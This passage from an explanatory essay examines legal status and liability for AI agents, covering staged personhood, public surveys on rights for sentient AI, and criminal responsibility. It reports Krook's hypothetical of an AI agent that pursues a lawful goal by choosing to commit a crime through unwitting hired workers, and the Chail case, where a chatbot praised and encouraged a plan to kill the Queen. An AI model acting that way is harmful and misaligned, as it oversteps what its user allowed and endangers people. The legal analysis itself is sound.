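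A legislature could grant legal status to AI in stages. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, holds that the owner of an AI agent has ultimate responsibility for it, but imagines the law treating such agents first as artifacts, later as minors and eventually as responsible individuals. The comparison with minors is useful because it separates legal capacities that people tend to lump together. A child can own a house and inherit money long before being old enough to sign most contracts. But children mature fairly predictably, and nobody has an equivalent timetable for software.

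### What the public would protect

In 2021 Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter published a survey that asked 1,061 American adults about AI that can feel pleasure and pain, assuming it exists. About a third would grant it legal personhood, or the right to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases, the lowest share for any of the nine groups in the survey. The other groups included animals, companies and people living in the far future. When asked how much legal protection each group should have, respondents put sentient AI below every group except companies.

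A 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, found a similar level of support, with 38% of American adults favouring legal rights for sentient AI. About one in five believed some existing systems were already sentient.

Both surveys specified that the AI could feel, so doubts about whether machines have feelings shouldn't explain all of the low support, although some respondents may have found the assumption hard to accept. The results fit the idea that people judge a machine less favorably because of its origin, but neither survey tested whether a different name for the AI would change support.

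Support also depends on the right in question. In 2020 Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people opposed most of the proposed rights for AI and robots, but favoured protecting them from cruel treatment. In two further studies with 3,559 participants, Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish machines for causing harm, though they doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved. Participants were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which would leave the machines unable to pay fines.

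### Whether liability depends on the distinction

Suppose the company had used an old stock-control program whose one fixed rule was to order more chairs whenever a sensor reported too few. The sensor fails, and the program orders 1,000. The company owes the supplier the same amount as in the case of the AI purchasing agent, even though the AI has a goal by several tests of agency and this program has none by most of them.

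A program's independence can still matter as a fact. A court deciding whether the company was careless would want to know how much the program could spend without approval, how often it had made mistakes, and whether anyone was monitoring it. A program that chooses suppliers may need stricter limits than one that reorders the same chair every month. The court can consider all this without deciding whether the program is a tool or an agent.

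Legislators who wanted to protect the machine for its own sake would have to examine it more closely, and the relevant question would be whether it had interests. Kenton and colleagues' test can detect that a system adapts its actions to reach a goal, but not whether the system would suffer if it failed.

Criminal law is harder to apply to AI agents because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who gives an AI agent a lawful goal. The agent decides to commit a crime and hires people online to carry out the physical tasks, without telling them what the tasks are for. The user didn't intend a crime, the hired people don't know about one, and the law doesn't recognise a guilty mind in software. Calling the AI a tool doesn't make the user guilty, and calling it an agent in the philosophers' sense doesn't establish guilt either,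 since having a goal is not the same as having a guilty mind.

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It called the plan "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook thinks that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime.

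Krook considers holding AI agents themselves criminally responsible but finds this unsatisfying in practice, and would instead place duties on people. Users and the workers whom agents hire would be liable for risks that are common knowledge, even without criminal intent, and anyone who knowingly bypassed an AI system's safeguards would commit an offence. Developers would be responsible for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Some people would therefore be guilty of crimes they never meant to commit, including a worker who only delivered a parcel, so a legislature that adopted the plan would have to define "common knowledge" narrowly.
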